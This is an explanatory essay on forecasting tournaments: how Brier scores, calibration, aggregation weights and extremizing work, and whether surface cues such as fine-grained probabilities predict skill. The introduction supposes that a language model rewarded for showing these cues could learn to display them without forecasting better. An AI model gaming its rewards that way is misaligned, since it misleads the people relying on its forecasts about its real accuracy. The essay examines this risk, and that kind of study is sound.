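# Surface cues of forecaster skill and whether AI forecasters could learn to fake them

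## How forecasts are scored, and why skill is judged before outcomes are known

A probability forecast attaches a number between 0% and 100% to a question about the future, such as whether a head of state will leave office before a given date. In a forecasting tournament, hundreds or thousands of people answer such questions, and the organisers combine the answers into one crowd forecast. They can usually improve it by giving good forecasters more weight. To find good forecasters, they can wait for resolution, when a question's outcome becomes known, and see who came closest. Where waiting is impractical, researchers use surface cues, which are features of forecasts or forecasting behaviour that anyone can measure without knowing the outcomes. Examples include stating probabilities very finely (63% instead of 60%), giving probabilities far from 50%, staying close to other forecasters, revising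 often and writing careful explanations.

Researchers found these cues in people who had little reason to fake them. Language models now make forecasts too, and developers train them by rewarding some outputs over others. A model rewarded for showing the cues might learn to show them without forecasting any better. The harm would depend on how closely the cues track skill to begin with, and on how skill is scored.

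### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the candidate wins and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if the candidate loses. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Many tournament researchers double these numbers, so their scores run from 0 to 2.

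The squaring has a purpose. If the forecaster really believes 70%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Rounding up to 100% raises that to 0.30, and retreating to 50% raises it to 0.25. In general, someone who believes p and reports q expects

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is uncertainty that the forecaster cannot remove. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when q equals p. A scoring rule is proper if an honest report gives the best expected score. Absolute error is not proper. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected error of 0.42 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%, so exaggerating lowers their expected error.

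Even with a proper score, prizes can weaken the incentive to report honest probabilities. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, points out that rewarding only first place tempts people in second or third to gamble on overconfident forecasts near the end. Leaders are tempted to be too cautious. MacKay was leading a football forecasting tournament at the University of York's mathematics department with a few games to go, and protected the lead by submitting more cautious probabilities than those he had calculated. The submitted probabilities turned out to be almost exactly the same as the bookmakers', which the runner-up had been copying throughout the tournament.

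### Calibration and discrimination

Two people can earn a middling Brier score for different reasons. Suppose ten of twenty questions resolve as yes. Ana answers 50% to all of them. A forecaster is calibrated if events given each probability happen about that often, so Ana is perfectly calibrated. But Ana has no idea which ten events will happen, and scores 0.25. Ben gives 90% to ten of the questions, of which eight resolve as yes, and 10% to the other ten, of which two do. Ben is overconfident but discriminates well, giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not, and scores 0.17.

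The standard decomposition, which MacKay derives, splits an average Brier score into uncertainty, minus discrimination, plus calibration error. For Ben that is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.01. The 0.09 is the squared distance between the 80% or 20% of events that happened in each group and the 50% that happened overall; the 0.01 is the squared distance between Ben's 90% and the 80% that came true. (MacKay, like much of the literature, calls the discrimination term "resolution", which has nothing to do with a question resolving.)

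Anyone who noticed Ben's error could correct it by moving every 90% to 80% and every 10% to 20%, which would lower his score to 0.16. Ana's forecasts can't be improved by a similar rule, because they are all 50% and so don't distinguish one event from another. A forecaster who knows little can therefore be well calibrated by staying near the base rate, but discrimination requires information about the particular case.

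### Comparing people who answer different questions

Tournament participants usually choose which questions to answer, so raw average scores can mislead. A forecaster who says 10% every morning in a town where it rains one day in ten averages a Brier score of 0.09, while one who says 50% in a town where it rains half the days averages 0.25, even though neither knows anything beyond the local climate.

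The usual remedy is to standardize scores within each question. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, take a forecaster's average daily Brier score on a question, subtract the mean score of peers on that question, and divide by the standard deviation of the peers' scores. They then average the results over all the questions the person answered. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who scores 0.10 on a hard question, where peers average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.10, gets a standardized score of −1. One who scores 0.04 on an easy question, where peers average 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.01, gets +1, which is worse despite the better raw score.

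Standardized scores also have weaknesses. They measure skill only relative to the other forecasters, and they exaggerate trivial differences on questions that nearly everyone gets right, because the divisor is small. The second problem seems mild in practice, since Atanasov and Himmelstein found a correlation of 0.96 between standardized scores and scores that only subtract the peer mean. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) also compares forecasters within questions, normalizing Brier scores question by question, and its forecaster-level correlations include only people with at least ten questions in a season. Comparing within questions may matter even more for AI forecasters. In a comparison of seven models, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) reports evidence that the choice of questions can strongly influence measured performance, and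 recommends that benchmarks break their scores down by question.

### Why organisers do not wait

Even a fair score needs many questions to separate skill from luck. If two forecasters' answers differ by 0.1 on every question, the difference between their Brier scores on one question has a standard deviation of at most 0.1, reached when the event is a coin toss. Over 100 independent questions, the standard deviation of the average difference falls to at most 0.01. Their average scores must therefore differ by more than about 0.02 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, which is the bound MacKay gives.

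If one forecaster always states the true probability and the other is always ten percentage points off, the expected gap in their scores is only 0.1², or 0.01. On evenly balanced questions, a gap that small would need about 400 resolutions to pass the same test. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, recommends numbers of the same order: at least 140 resolved predictions before ranking agents, and two and a half times as many rounds before claiming an edge below 0.02.

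An organiser with enough money and patience can ask enough questions to identify skilled forecasters from their results. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a US intelligence tournament from 2011 to 2015, posed over 100 questions a season, waited about nine months, and named the top 2% of participants "superforecasters". Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend this approach to anyone who can afford it.

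Many people who rely on forecasts have to judge a forecaster's skill before they can score enough resolved questions. A public tournament on existential risk may include questions that stay open for a hundred years, too long for the results to help anyone weight the answers. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, give the more ordinary example of a newly hired political or financial analyst whose manager has to decide how far to trust the first forecasts. A small organisation may be able to wait but lack the resources to write and resolve a hundred questions. Outcomes also have a statistical drawback, because a single yes or no is a noisy stand-in for the probability a perfect forecaster would have given. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that comparing forecasts with the crowd's can measure skill with less error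 than comparing them with outcomes.

### Five families of signs

Atanasov and Himmelstein catalogued more than 40 proposed measures for spotting skilled forecasters and sorted them into five families, roughly from strongest to weakest.

Accuracy measures include Brier scores and their components, as well as contribution scores, which show how much worse the crowd forecast becomes when the organiser leaves one person out. All of these require known outcomes. Measures of closeness to peers can be calculated immediately because they replace the outcome with the consensus, which is the combined forecast of the peer group. For example, a person who says 70% when the consensus is 80% receives a proxy score of (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.01.

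The behavioural family is the most varied. It covers how often people log in, how often and how far they revise their forecasts, how far those forecasts lie from 50%, how fine-grained their probabilities are, whether those probabilities obey the laws of probability, what their written reasons look like, and which questions they skip. The fourth family is psychological tests, which measure reasoning ability, thinking style and personality. The last is expertise, measured by knowledge tests, degrees, publications, media appearances and people's own ratings of how much they know.

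Surface cues, as defined above, are the measures of behaviour and of how close a forecaster's forecasts are to those of peers. An organiser can compute them on the first day from the forecasts and the platform's logs. They are also the measures that a forecaster can change just by forecasting differently.

### The Good Judgment Project sample

Much of the evidence on individual cues comes from 515 participants in the Good Judgment Project, which posed 481 questions over four seasons. The questions were mainly geopolitical and stayed open for a median of 81 days. Atanasov and colleagues selected participants who had worked without access to anyone else's forecasts and had revised a forecast on at least ten questions. On average, these participants attempted 113 questions and made two forecasts on each. Atanasov and Himmelstein later used the same sample to compare a wider range of cues.

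Someone surprised by late news will make one large revision and also score badly on that question, so large revisions and large errors will be correlated even if revision habits reveal nothing lasting about the person. In both analyses, the researchers therefore randomly divided each participant's questions into two halves, correlated the cue on one half with standardized error on the other, and then swapped the halves. Because the correlation is with error, a negative value means the cue is associated with better accuracy. This design tests whether a cue predicts accuracy on questions other than those used to measure it, but only within the same committed and fairly well-educated group.

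Past accuracy is the benchmark for other predictors of skill. When questions were split randomly in half, forecasters' standardized error on one half correlated at 0.74 with their standardized error on the other. Leaderboard ranks were less stable from year to year, with correlations of 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. Atanasov and Himmelstein conclude that assessments of skill become less reliable with time. This is plausible, since random halves mix questions from the same months, when a person is likely to be equally diligent on both. Part of the drop may also come from how the leaderboards treated skipped questions. They filled in a typical peer score, which pulls participants' scores towards the middle.

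The 0.74 figure also varies between settings. In a later tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the equivalent figure was 0.36 among volunteers from the open web and 0.54 among paid online workers. In the Good Judgment Project's prediction markets, where participants traded on outcomes instead of stating probabilities, the season-to-season figures for ranks by earnings were only 0.25 and 0.18. Trading profit also depends on the size and timing of bets, as *Foresight Arena* notes, so it is a less clear measure of what a person knew.

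Measures that use no outcomes usually predict accuracy far less well than track records do. Across the earlier studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed, the median absolute correlation between such measures and accuracy was 0.20. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, which is about 4% for the median measure and 55% for a track record in the 515-person sample. The comparison is rough because the earlier studies used different people and scores, and because a study that measures accuracy on fewer questions will find weaker correlations however good the cue is.

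In the same sample, the best forecasters stood out more for discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't, than for calibration. Discrimination on one half of the questions correlated at −0.57 with error on the other half, while calibration error correlated at 0.36. Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, so a cue that went only with good calibration would miss most of the skill an organiser wants to find.

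Holding an advanced degree and self-rated expertise had almost no correlation with forecasting error (0.01 and 0.00). Tests of reasoning ability predicted error better, with a correlation of −0.27. A test designed to measure forecasting skill may do better still. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, although some of its tasks are real forecasting questions, so it relies partly on a small track record.

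In a well-known 2005 study of political experts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that "foxes", who draw on many perspectives, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who see the world through one big idea. But among Good Judgment Project participants, the questionnaire that sorts people into foxes and hedgehogs had no significant relation to accuracy. This may be because the participants were members of the public rather than professional experts. Atanasov and Himmelstein also raise the possibility that a self-report measure loses some of its validity once it is famous, because respondents learn which answers make them look good.

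Two questions therefore apply to every surface cue. The first is whether it predicts accuracy among people who are not trying to show it. The Good Judgment Project data suit this question well, since participants received gift certificates for taking part and no money for accuracy or for revising their forecasts. The second is how easily someone without skill can produce the cue. For example, a forecaster can type 63 instead of 60 without knowing anything about the topic. A correlation from 2011 to 2015 is of little help in answering this second question.

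## How aggregation schemes turn behaviour into weight

A surface cue affects a crowd forecast only if some step in the calculation depends on it. Most published schemes follow roughly the same steps. The organiser collects the forecasts, drops the stale ones, gives each remaining forecaster a weight, takes the weighted average, and extremizes it (pushes it away from 50% by a fixed formula).

The Good Judgment Project's algorithm is a well-documented example. The version that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe keeps the most recent 72% of forecasts on a question, gives more weight to people who update more often on that question, and extremizes the average with a constant of 1.5. They used it to calculate the consensus for proxy scores and had not tuned the settings for maximum accuracy.

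### A case with four forecasters

Suppose four people forecast whether a head of state will leave office by the end of the year. To keep the arithmetic simple, the aggregate uses only each person's latest forecast, weighted in proportion to the number of forecasts that person has made on the question.

| Forecaster | Latest forecast | When | Forecasts so far | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
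| Carla | 25% | 60 days ago | 1 | none (stale) |
| Dev | 50% | 12 days ago | 1 | 1/6 |
| Ewa | 65% | 5 days ago | 2 | 1/3 |
| Farid | 80% | yesterday | 3 | 1/2 |

The simple average of all four forecasts is 55%. Since 72% of four is 2.9, the organiser keeps the three newest, which average 65%. Weighting them raises the average to (1 × 50 + 2 × 65 + 3 × 80) / 6 = 70%, and extremizing raises it to 78%. Together, these steps cut the crowd's Brier score from 0.20 to 0.05 if the leader leaves, but raise it from 0.30 to 0.61 if the leader stays.

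Farid's forecast makes up half of the average, even though the organiser doesn't know whether Farid's past forecasts were accurate. The same rule would give Dev more weight for repeating a forecast. If Dev re-enters 50% five more times without reading any news, Dev's weight rises from 1 to 6, the average falls to 61%, and the extremized forecast falls from 78% to 66%. An organiser could ignore repeated forecasts, as Atanasov and Himmelstein do when they measure how often people update, but Dev could get around this by alternating between 50% and 51%.

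### Recency and weights in practice

Dropping old forecasts removes those that miss recent news, such as Carla's 25%, which predates two months of it. But it also leaves fewer forecasts to cancel out one another's errors, so the best cut-off depends on the crowd. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports the settings that the Good Judgment Project estimated from its first three seasons for use in the fourth. For ordinary teams, with 430 forecasters in all, the algorithm kept only the most recent 20% of forecasts. For the 139 superforecasters working in teams, it kept 73%. A large crowd still has enough forecasts left after dropping a larger share, and superforecasters' older forecasts may also have been less out of date.

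The weights in that season were based on past accuracy, how often people updated their forecasts, time spent on the platform, and scores on tests of intelligence and of political knowledge. Past accuracy counted far more than the other factors. The most accurate forecaster received about 16 times the weight of the median forecaster in the ordinary teams, and about 13 times in the elite ones.

Ratios that large can come from modest differences in accuracy. Huang, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020), in *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation*, write a scheme of this kind as

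combined forecast ∝ Σ d × w^γ × p

where p is a forecast, d shrinks as the forecast ages, w is the forecaster's weight and γ controls how unequal the weights are. They set w to the inverse of the person's average Brier score. Someone who averages 0.10 then has twice the w of someone who averages 0.20. If γ is 1, that person has twice the influence, and if γ is 4, sixteen times.

How an organiser combines forecasts can matter as much as how they collect them. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a Good Judgment Project experiment with more than 2,400 participants and 261 events, compared direct probability forecasts with a prediction market. Market prices beat the simple mean of the forecasts. Team forecasts beat the market once the researchers had favoured recent forecasts, applied weights based on past performance, and recalibrated the result. This supports using the three steps together but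 provides little evidence about any one of them.

### Why an average is too timid

The extremizing formula is

p̂ = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where p is the average forecast and a is the extremizing constant. With p = 0.70 and a = 1.5, the top is 0.70^1.5 = 0.586, the other term is 0.30^1.5 = 0.164, and the result is 0.586 / 0.750 = 0.78. Put another way, the formula raises the odds to the power a, so odds of 2.33 to 1 become 3.56 to 1. An average of 50% stays where it is. When a is 1 nothing changes, and when a is below 1 the forecast moves towards 50%.

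An aggregate forecast can be justified in being more confident than the average of the individual forecasts. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, explain why with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is the two-headed one. Each sees one flip, which comes up heads. The two-headed coin always lands heads and the fair coin does so half the time, so the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of the two-headed coin and each forecaster correctly says 2/3.

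If both forecasters watched the same flip, the right combined forecast is still 2/3. If they watched different flips and both saw heads, the odds become 4 to 1 and the right forecast is 4/5. Averaging gives 2/3 either way. With ten forecasters and ten separate flips, all heads, the odds would be 1,024 to 1 and the average would still be 2/3. Each forecaster is right to be cautious given what they do not know, but averaging preserves all of that caution even though the group knows much more.

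In this example the formula makes exactly the right correction if a equals the number of separate flips, which is 1 if the two people saw the same flip and 2 if they saw different ones. Real forecasters read some of the same articles and some different ones, which suggests a value between 1 and 2 for a pair of them. The organiser cannot work out the right value from the forecasts alone, because both cases produce the same pair of numbers, and so has to assume how much the forecasters' information overlaps or estimate a from past questions. Atanasov and colleagues, for example, report an estimate of 1.5 for the ordinary teams and 1.32 for the superforecasters.

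The formula also assumes that an uninformed person would say 50%. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, and two forecasters with separate evidence each arrive at 20%. Combining their evidence properly gives 36%, because each found a reason to raise the probability. With a = 1.5, the formula turns 20% into 11%, almost back to the base rate. Extremizing works best where 50% is a reasonable starting point, or where forecasters have gathered enough evidence to put their forecasts on the correct side of 50%.

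### Extremizing the crowd is different from rewarding extreme people

Extremizing happens after the organiser has averaged the forecasts, so it doesn't change anyone's weight in that average. Farid's forecast has half the weight whether a is 1 or 3. But a rule that gives people more weight when their own forecasts are far from 50% also gives them a reason to exaggerate.

An underconfident average forecast doesn't show that the individual forecasters are underconfident. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) report in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* that individuals tended to be overconfident and averages underconfident. The SAGE team, which competed in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition with a system that combined human and machine forecasts, therefore made individual forecasts less extreme and the combined forecast more extreme. The net effect was a slightly more extreme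 final forecast.

Too much extremizing also makes forecasts less accurate. SAGE's most accurate method pulled combined forecasts towards 50% at the start of the season and extremized them only lightly by the end. Its Brier score was 0.153, against 0.170 for the best method in a control condition that used neither machine forecasts nor historical charts (both scores are halved to fit the 0 to 1 scale). The team estimated that applying its way of combining human forecasts to the control group's forecasts would have closed about 31% of that gap. In retrospect, the team identified the lighter extremizing as the method's distinguishing feature and did not credit any of its behavioural weights.

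### Explicit weights, selection and fitted models

A cue can gain influence by design, as several did in SAGE. SAGE kept the most recent 40% of forecasts on each question and discounted the older ones among them. It then gave more weight to people with good track records, people who updated often and in small steps, and people who wrote longer rationales with more sources and numbers. Anyone who reads that description can tell which behaviour increases a forecaster's weight.

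Selecting a smaller crowd is a blunter method, since everyone left out gets a weight of zero. The Good Judgment Project selected its superforecasters on accuracy. In the fourth season, a simple average of their latest forecasts had a Brier score 15% lower than the full algorithm achieved with the ordinary teams, even though the ordinary crowd was three times the size. Part of that advantage may come from superforecasters working together in teams, which reweighting the ordinary crowd would not reproduce.

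Organisers can also use cues to select forecasters. The firm that screened SAGE's participants removed some mid-season after judging the content of their written justifications to be poor. Payment also shaped the behaviour used to set the weights. Participants earned $20 for a weekly task of at least five forecasts, three of which had to be updates where possible, so some of the updating that SAGE counted in a forecaster's favour was a requirement of the paid task.

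In a fitted model, past data determine how much each cue counts. The organiser records many features of each forecaster or forecast, gathers questions with known outcomes, and has a program find the combination of features that would have produced the best crowd forecasts. If people who wrote long rationales were more accurate in the training data, the model can give rationale length a positive weight without anyone deciding that it should. If those people also updated often, the data may not show which habit accounts for their accuracy, and the model may split the weight between the two more or less arbitrarily.

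Explicit and learned weights can overlap. The Good Judgment Project's researchers chose the features in their algorithm, then estimated the settings with elastic net regression, a method that shrinks the influence of features that add little. The SAGE team gave explicit weight to rationales' length, sources and numbers, and also tested machine-learning methods that used linguistic features of the questions and rationales. Most of these methods did worse than the simpler weights. Benjamin and colleagues put this down to a shortage of training data, because few questions had resolved early in the season and new kinds of question kept arriving.

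Huang and colleagues built a model from 98,258 forecasts on 375 questions. It represents each forecast by its stated probabilities, a list of numbers learned for the forecaster, and features such as how many people have forecast and how much they disagree. It then compares the forecast's representation with a representation of the question's text and the current date, and weights the forecast by how well the two match. The same person's forecasts can therefore get a large weight on an interest-rate question and a small one on an election.

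| Method | Mean Brier score (halved to the 0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|
| Average with recency only | 0.161 |
| Recency and extremizing | 0.160 |
| Recency, extremizing and track-record weights | 0.152 |
| Fitted model | 0.126 |

These scores come from cross-validation, in which the researchers repeatedly trained the model on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. A live system faces a harder task because it can learn only from questions that have already resolved. Huang and colleagues list no features of written rationales among the model's inputs, so its success is better evidence for learning who is accurate on which questions than for rewarding a style of explanation.

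### Which cues carry explicit weight

In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) tested a set of methods that includes giving people more weight for stating probabilities finely or for being extreme. They designed the set for cases where nobody can score the experts on similar questions beforehand, so they built the weights from other signs of good performance. They also tried measures of reasoning, engagement, prior knowledge and openness to changing one's mind. Neither the Good Judgment Project nor SAGE reports weighting people by granularity or extremity.

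The documentation page *LinearWAgg* defines the granularity weight as the share of a person's estimates that are not multiples of 5%. Someone who always gives estimates like 63% or 41% gets full weight, and someone who always uses multiples of 5% gets none. The extremity weight is the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the forecast probability. It runs from 0.5 for a forecast of 50% to 1 for a forecast of 0% or 100%, so the most confident forecaster can have at most twice the weight of the least confident. Another method on the page gives less weight to people whose estimates are far from the group's median.

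These formulas are still available in the software package aggreCAT, which had a new release in May 2026, according to its manual, *Package {aggreCAT}* (2026).

| Cue | Where it carries explicit weight |
|---|---|
| Recent forecasts | Good Judgment Project, SAGE, Metaculus |
| Frequent updating | Good Judgment Project, SAGE |
| Small revisions | SAGE |
| Time on the platform | Good Judgment Project (fourth season) |
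| Long rationales with sources and numbers | SAGE |
| Fine-grained probabilities | aggreCAT |
| Extreme individual forecasts | aggreCAT |
| Closeness to the group's median | aggreCAT |

The literature treats other cues as marks of skill, but none of these schemes gives them an explicit weight. Atanasov and Himmelstein's catalogue includes clicks on news articles, the reading level of rationales, how much rationales focus on the past or the future, and a habit of skipping questions that have no correct answer. Sometimes a cue that one scheme weights is only reported as an observation elsewhere. *Wanted*, a blog post on a forecasting system called DAGGRE, reports that the contributions that most improve accuracy are more extreme, more recent and more confident, and come from people who contribute more often. The post uses this finding to argue for finding an elite crowd, and does not propose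 a formula that would reward people for being extreme.

Metaculus, a large public forecasting platform, publishes a simpler rule. It describes its Community Prediction as a median of users' forecasts weighted by recency, and says that track records enter a separate Metaculus Prediction. Its page *Less Noise, More Truth* likewise calls the Community Prediction a time-weighted aggregation of all forecasts. Neither description mentions granularity, extremity or the quality of comments. Weighting by recency still favours people who often return to a question, even if they have learned nothing since their last visit.

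The case for adding more cues to such a rule is weak so far. Hanea and colleagues compared their methods on forecasts of whether social-science findings would replicate, and on two datasets from a US intelligence research programme. Most of the methods beat the simple average and the median, but most performed very similarly, so the choice of cue seldom mattered much.

A larger test found even less. In *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms challenges the predictability of wisdom*, König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues (2026) had 129 research teams submit 516 algorithms for combining forecasts from the same 1,182 people on economics, politics, climate and sports over six months. The teams expected various features of their algorithms to predict accuracy, and were overconfident about how well their own would do. No feature consistently explained which algorithms did better. The main exception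 was the use of past outcomes, usually to calculate forecasters' earlier errors or to train a model, which was associated with greater accuracy in politics and climate.

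## Stating probabilities finely

The granularity weight in aggreCAT gives the most influence to people whose estimates avoid multiples of 5%. This could be justified if fine distinctions carry information, so that rounding a 63% forecast to 60% makes it less accurate, or if people who write numbers like 63% are better forecasters than people who write 60%. Either claim could be true without the other. A mediocre forecaster's 63% may be slightly more accurate than 60% would have been, while a much better forecaster sticks to multiples of ten. In *Returns to Precision*, a slide presentation on the Good Judgment Project, Mellers also asks separately how many distinctions forecasters make and how many they need.

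### What coarser forecasts lose

Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested whether fine distinctions between probabilities carry information (*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, 2018). They used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, made by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. Each person had made at least 25 predictions in a season.

The researchers wanted to know what intelligence analysts lose by writing "likely" or "we judge" instead of a number. They divided the probability scale into bins that match such language and replaced every forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With three equal bins, for example, a forecast of 70% becomes 83.3%. They calculated the percentage change in a group's Brier score on each question and averaged the changes across questions. They used the question as the unit of analysis to avoid counting hundreds of thousands of overlapping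 forecasts as independent evidence.

Two versions used seven bins. One had equal bins about 14 points wide. The other followed the official vocabulary of the US Director of National Intelligence, which has narrow categories at the ends of the scale ("almost certain" means 95% to 99%) and wider ones elsewhere.

| Group | Brier score before rounding | Seven official bins | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
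|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | +0.7% | +1.9% | +11.8% | +31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | +0.5% | +0.5% | +5.9% | +15.0% |
| Trained people in teams | 0.136 | +0.8% | +3.3% | +17.8% | +48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | +6.1% | +40.4% | +236.1% | +562.0% |

Better forecasters lose more accuracy when their forecasts are rounded into bins, as we would expect if their fine distinctions carry more information. But the superforecasters' percentage losses look so large partly because their Brier scores were already close to zero on many questions. If someone gives 2% to an event that does not happen, rounding the forecast to the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal bins, about 7%, raises the Brier score from 0.0004 to 0.0051. That is an increase of more than 1,000%, but of only 0.0047 points. The superforecasters' median losses, 55% with three bins and 142% with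 two, were much smaller than their mean losses.

Most of the superforecasters' loss also comes from the ends of the scale. The official vocabulary has as many bins as the equal division, but its narrower end categories cut their average loss from 40.4% to 6.1%. Friedman and colleagues also examined each equal bin separately. Rounding worsened superforecasters' scores by an average of 86% in the lowest and highest bins, compared with 1.8% in the middle bin. Superforecasters lost some accuracy in every part of the scale, but they mainly needed to be able to say 2% instead of 7%. Outside the end categories, none of the bins in the table is narrower than ten points, so these results cannot show how much accuracy forecasters gain by saying 63% instead of 60%.

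Rounding sometimes helped ordinary forecasters. Across all forecasters, moving the most extreme forecasts to the midpoints of their bins improved the median Brier score by 0.5%. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the median improvement was 7.5%. This is probably because some of these forecasts were overconfident and rounding pulled them towards 50%. A rounding test therefore measures the combined effect of losing real information and correcting overconfidence.

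### Do better forecasters use finer numbers?

*Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, did much to popularize the idea that unround numbers mark a good forecaster. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Econlib (2015), Tetlock credits Barbara Mellers with showing that forecasters who give probabilities in multiples of ten are less accurate than those who use multiples of five, who are in turn less accurate than those who use single percentage points. The passage also reports that superforecasters lost accuracy even when their forecasts were rounded to the nearest 5 points, whereas regular forecasters lost little from rounding to the nearest 20.

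The 5-point figure is probably too strong. The research behind it appears to be *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015), in which rounding to the nearest 10 points made superforecasters' scores significantly worse. Two comparison groups lost accuracy only when the researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest third of the scale. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) repeated the 5-point figure and concluded that superforecasters were using all 101 whole percentages, then added a note that the correct figure may be 10.

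Even a correct figure from a rounding test would not show whether people who use fine numbers are more skilled. Friedman and colleagues came closer to answering this by estimating how many bins each person's forecasts could support. They defined this as the smallest number of equal bins at which the median loss of accuracy from rounding was no longer statistically detectable. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide.

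The researchers expected that people who used finer numbers would support more bins. They measured granularity as the share of a person's forecasts that were not multiples of ten, and included it in a regression with accuracy, number of questions, revisions, training and teamwork. Better accuracy, training and teamwork were each associated with more bins. The coefficient for granularity was slightly negative, at −0.19 bins per standard deviation, and not statistically significant. Counting forecasts that were not multiples of five gave similar results.

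This weakens the case for treating finely stated probabilities as evidence of skill in themselves. If two people are equally accurate, the one who writes 63% shows no sign of making more informative distinctions than the one who writes 60%. Granularity could still correlate with accuracy overall, because the regression compares people with similar Brier scores.

A correlation could also arise from averaging other people's estimates, which, as one Econlib reader points out, produces a number that is both finer and more accurate. If three teammates say 55%, 60% and 75%, their average is 63%. Pooling their judgments improves accuracy, and the unround number is a by-product. Superforecasters worked in teams and could see one another's forecasts, so some of their fine numbers may have come from averaging.

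Attention to a question can have the same effect. As a deadline approaches and nothing happens, a diligent forecaster might go from 10% to 4% and then to 1%, while someone who never returns to the question stays at 10%. The diligent forecaster will usually score better and will also have used more unround numbers. A granularity weight would then reward the unround numbers, even though the better score came from updating.

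About a quarter of forecasts in the Good Judgment Project were not multiples of five, few enough that such habits could affect the comparison. Friedman and colleagues found that 49% were multiples of ten and another 25% were other multiples of five.

The Econlib blogger called the link between granularity and accuracy "a deep finding that could easily reverse if widely known". Another reader cited Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it, and predicted that people who make up their forecasts would start quoting them to three decimal places.

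### What the last digit is worth

The Brier score's penalty for misreporting, (q − p)², shows how much is at stake. If a calibrated forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly within each bin, rounding them to the nearest multiple of h produces errors spread evenly between −h/2 and +h/2. The average squared error is then

h² / 12

Rounding to the nearest 10 points adds 0.10² / 12, or about 0.0008, to the Brier score, and rounding to the nearest 5 adds about 0.0002. The larger increase is about 0.5% of the average Brier score in Friedman and colleagues' data, which was 0.153.

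Losses this small are very hard to detect. On evenly balanced questions, one forecaster would need about 4,800 independent resolutions before a loss of 0.0008 was two standard errors above zero, and about 19,200 for a loss of 0.0002. Tournament researchers can need fewer questions by pooling many forecasters, whose rounding errors on the same question partly cancel. But they have only a few hundred questions, so a test could easily find no significant loss from rounding to the nearest 5 percentage points even if every digit carried information.

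The estimate of 11.3 bins for superforecasters therefore partly reflects the limits of the data. Friedman and colleagues similarly note that people who made more forecasts may support more bins simply because larger samples make small losses easier to detect.

A forecaster's distinctions also probably become gradually harder to detect as they get finer, because each forecast contains some error. They are unlikely to be meaningful down to some width and pure noise below it. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* (niplav, 2023) describes a hypothetical forecaster, Omar, who gives probabilities like 24.566% even though the events Omar puts at 5% and at 15% happen equally often. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy objects that this cannot hold everywhere on the scale. If Omar's 25% forecasts come true more often than the 5% ones, the 15% forecasts must come true at a different rate from at least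 one of them.

niplav has two further objections to rounding tests. Rounding can improve a forecast by luck, as when 75% becomes 80% and the event happens, so scores in a small dataset jump up and down as the bins widen. Very coarse rounding also moves every forecast to 50%, which helps anyone who was doing worse than chance.

As an alternative, niplav proposes adding noise to the probabilities. The test converts each probability to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), adds a random number from a range centred on zero, and converts the result back. On the log-odds scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as large a step as going from 50% to 67%. The test repeats this many times and averages the logarithmic scores, each of which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It then finds how wide the range must be to worsen the average by 0.01, a threshold that niplav calls probably arbitrary.

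| Forecasts | Width of noise needed |
|---|---|
| Metaculus | 1.19 |
| Good Judgment Project markets | 1.28 |
| PredictionBook (a public site for recording predictions) | 1.32 |
| Good Judgment Project surveys | 1.50 |

niplav reads a smaller width as greater precision. The scores do decline more smoothly than they do under rounding, but the test has a serious flaw: the average loss does not depend on what happened. If x is the log odds of a forecast, its logarithmic score is x − ln(1 + eˣ) when the event happens and −ln(1 + eˣ) when it does not. Noise that averages zero leaves the first x unchanged on average. All of the loss comes from ln(1 + eˣ), which is the same in both cases.

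If the log odds of an 80% forecast are moved up or down by 0.6 with equal chance, the forecast becomes 88% or 69%, and the average logarithmic score falls by 0.029 whether or not the event happens. The noise test would therefore give the same result for Omar as for someone who submitted identical numbers in which every digit was informative. The ranking in the table reflects how close each set of forecasts is to 0% or 100%, because noise in log odds lowers the average score less there.

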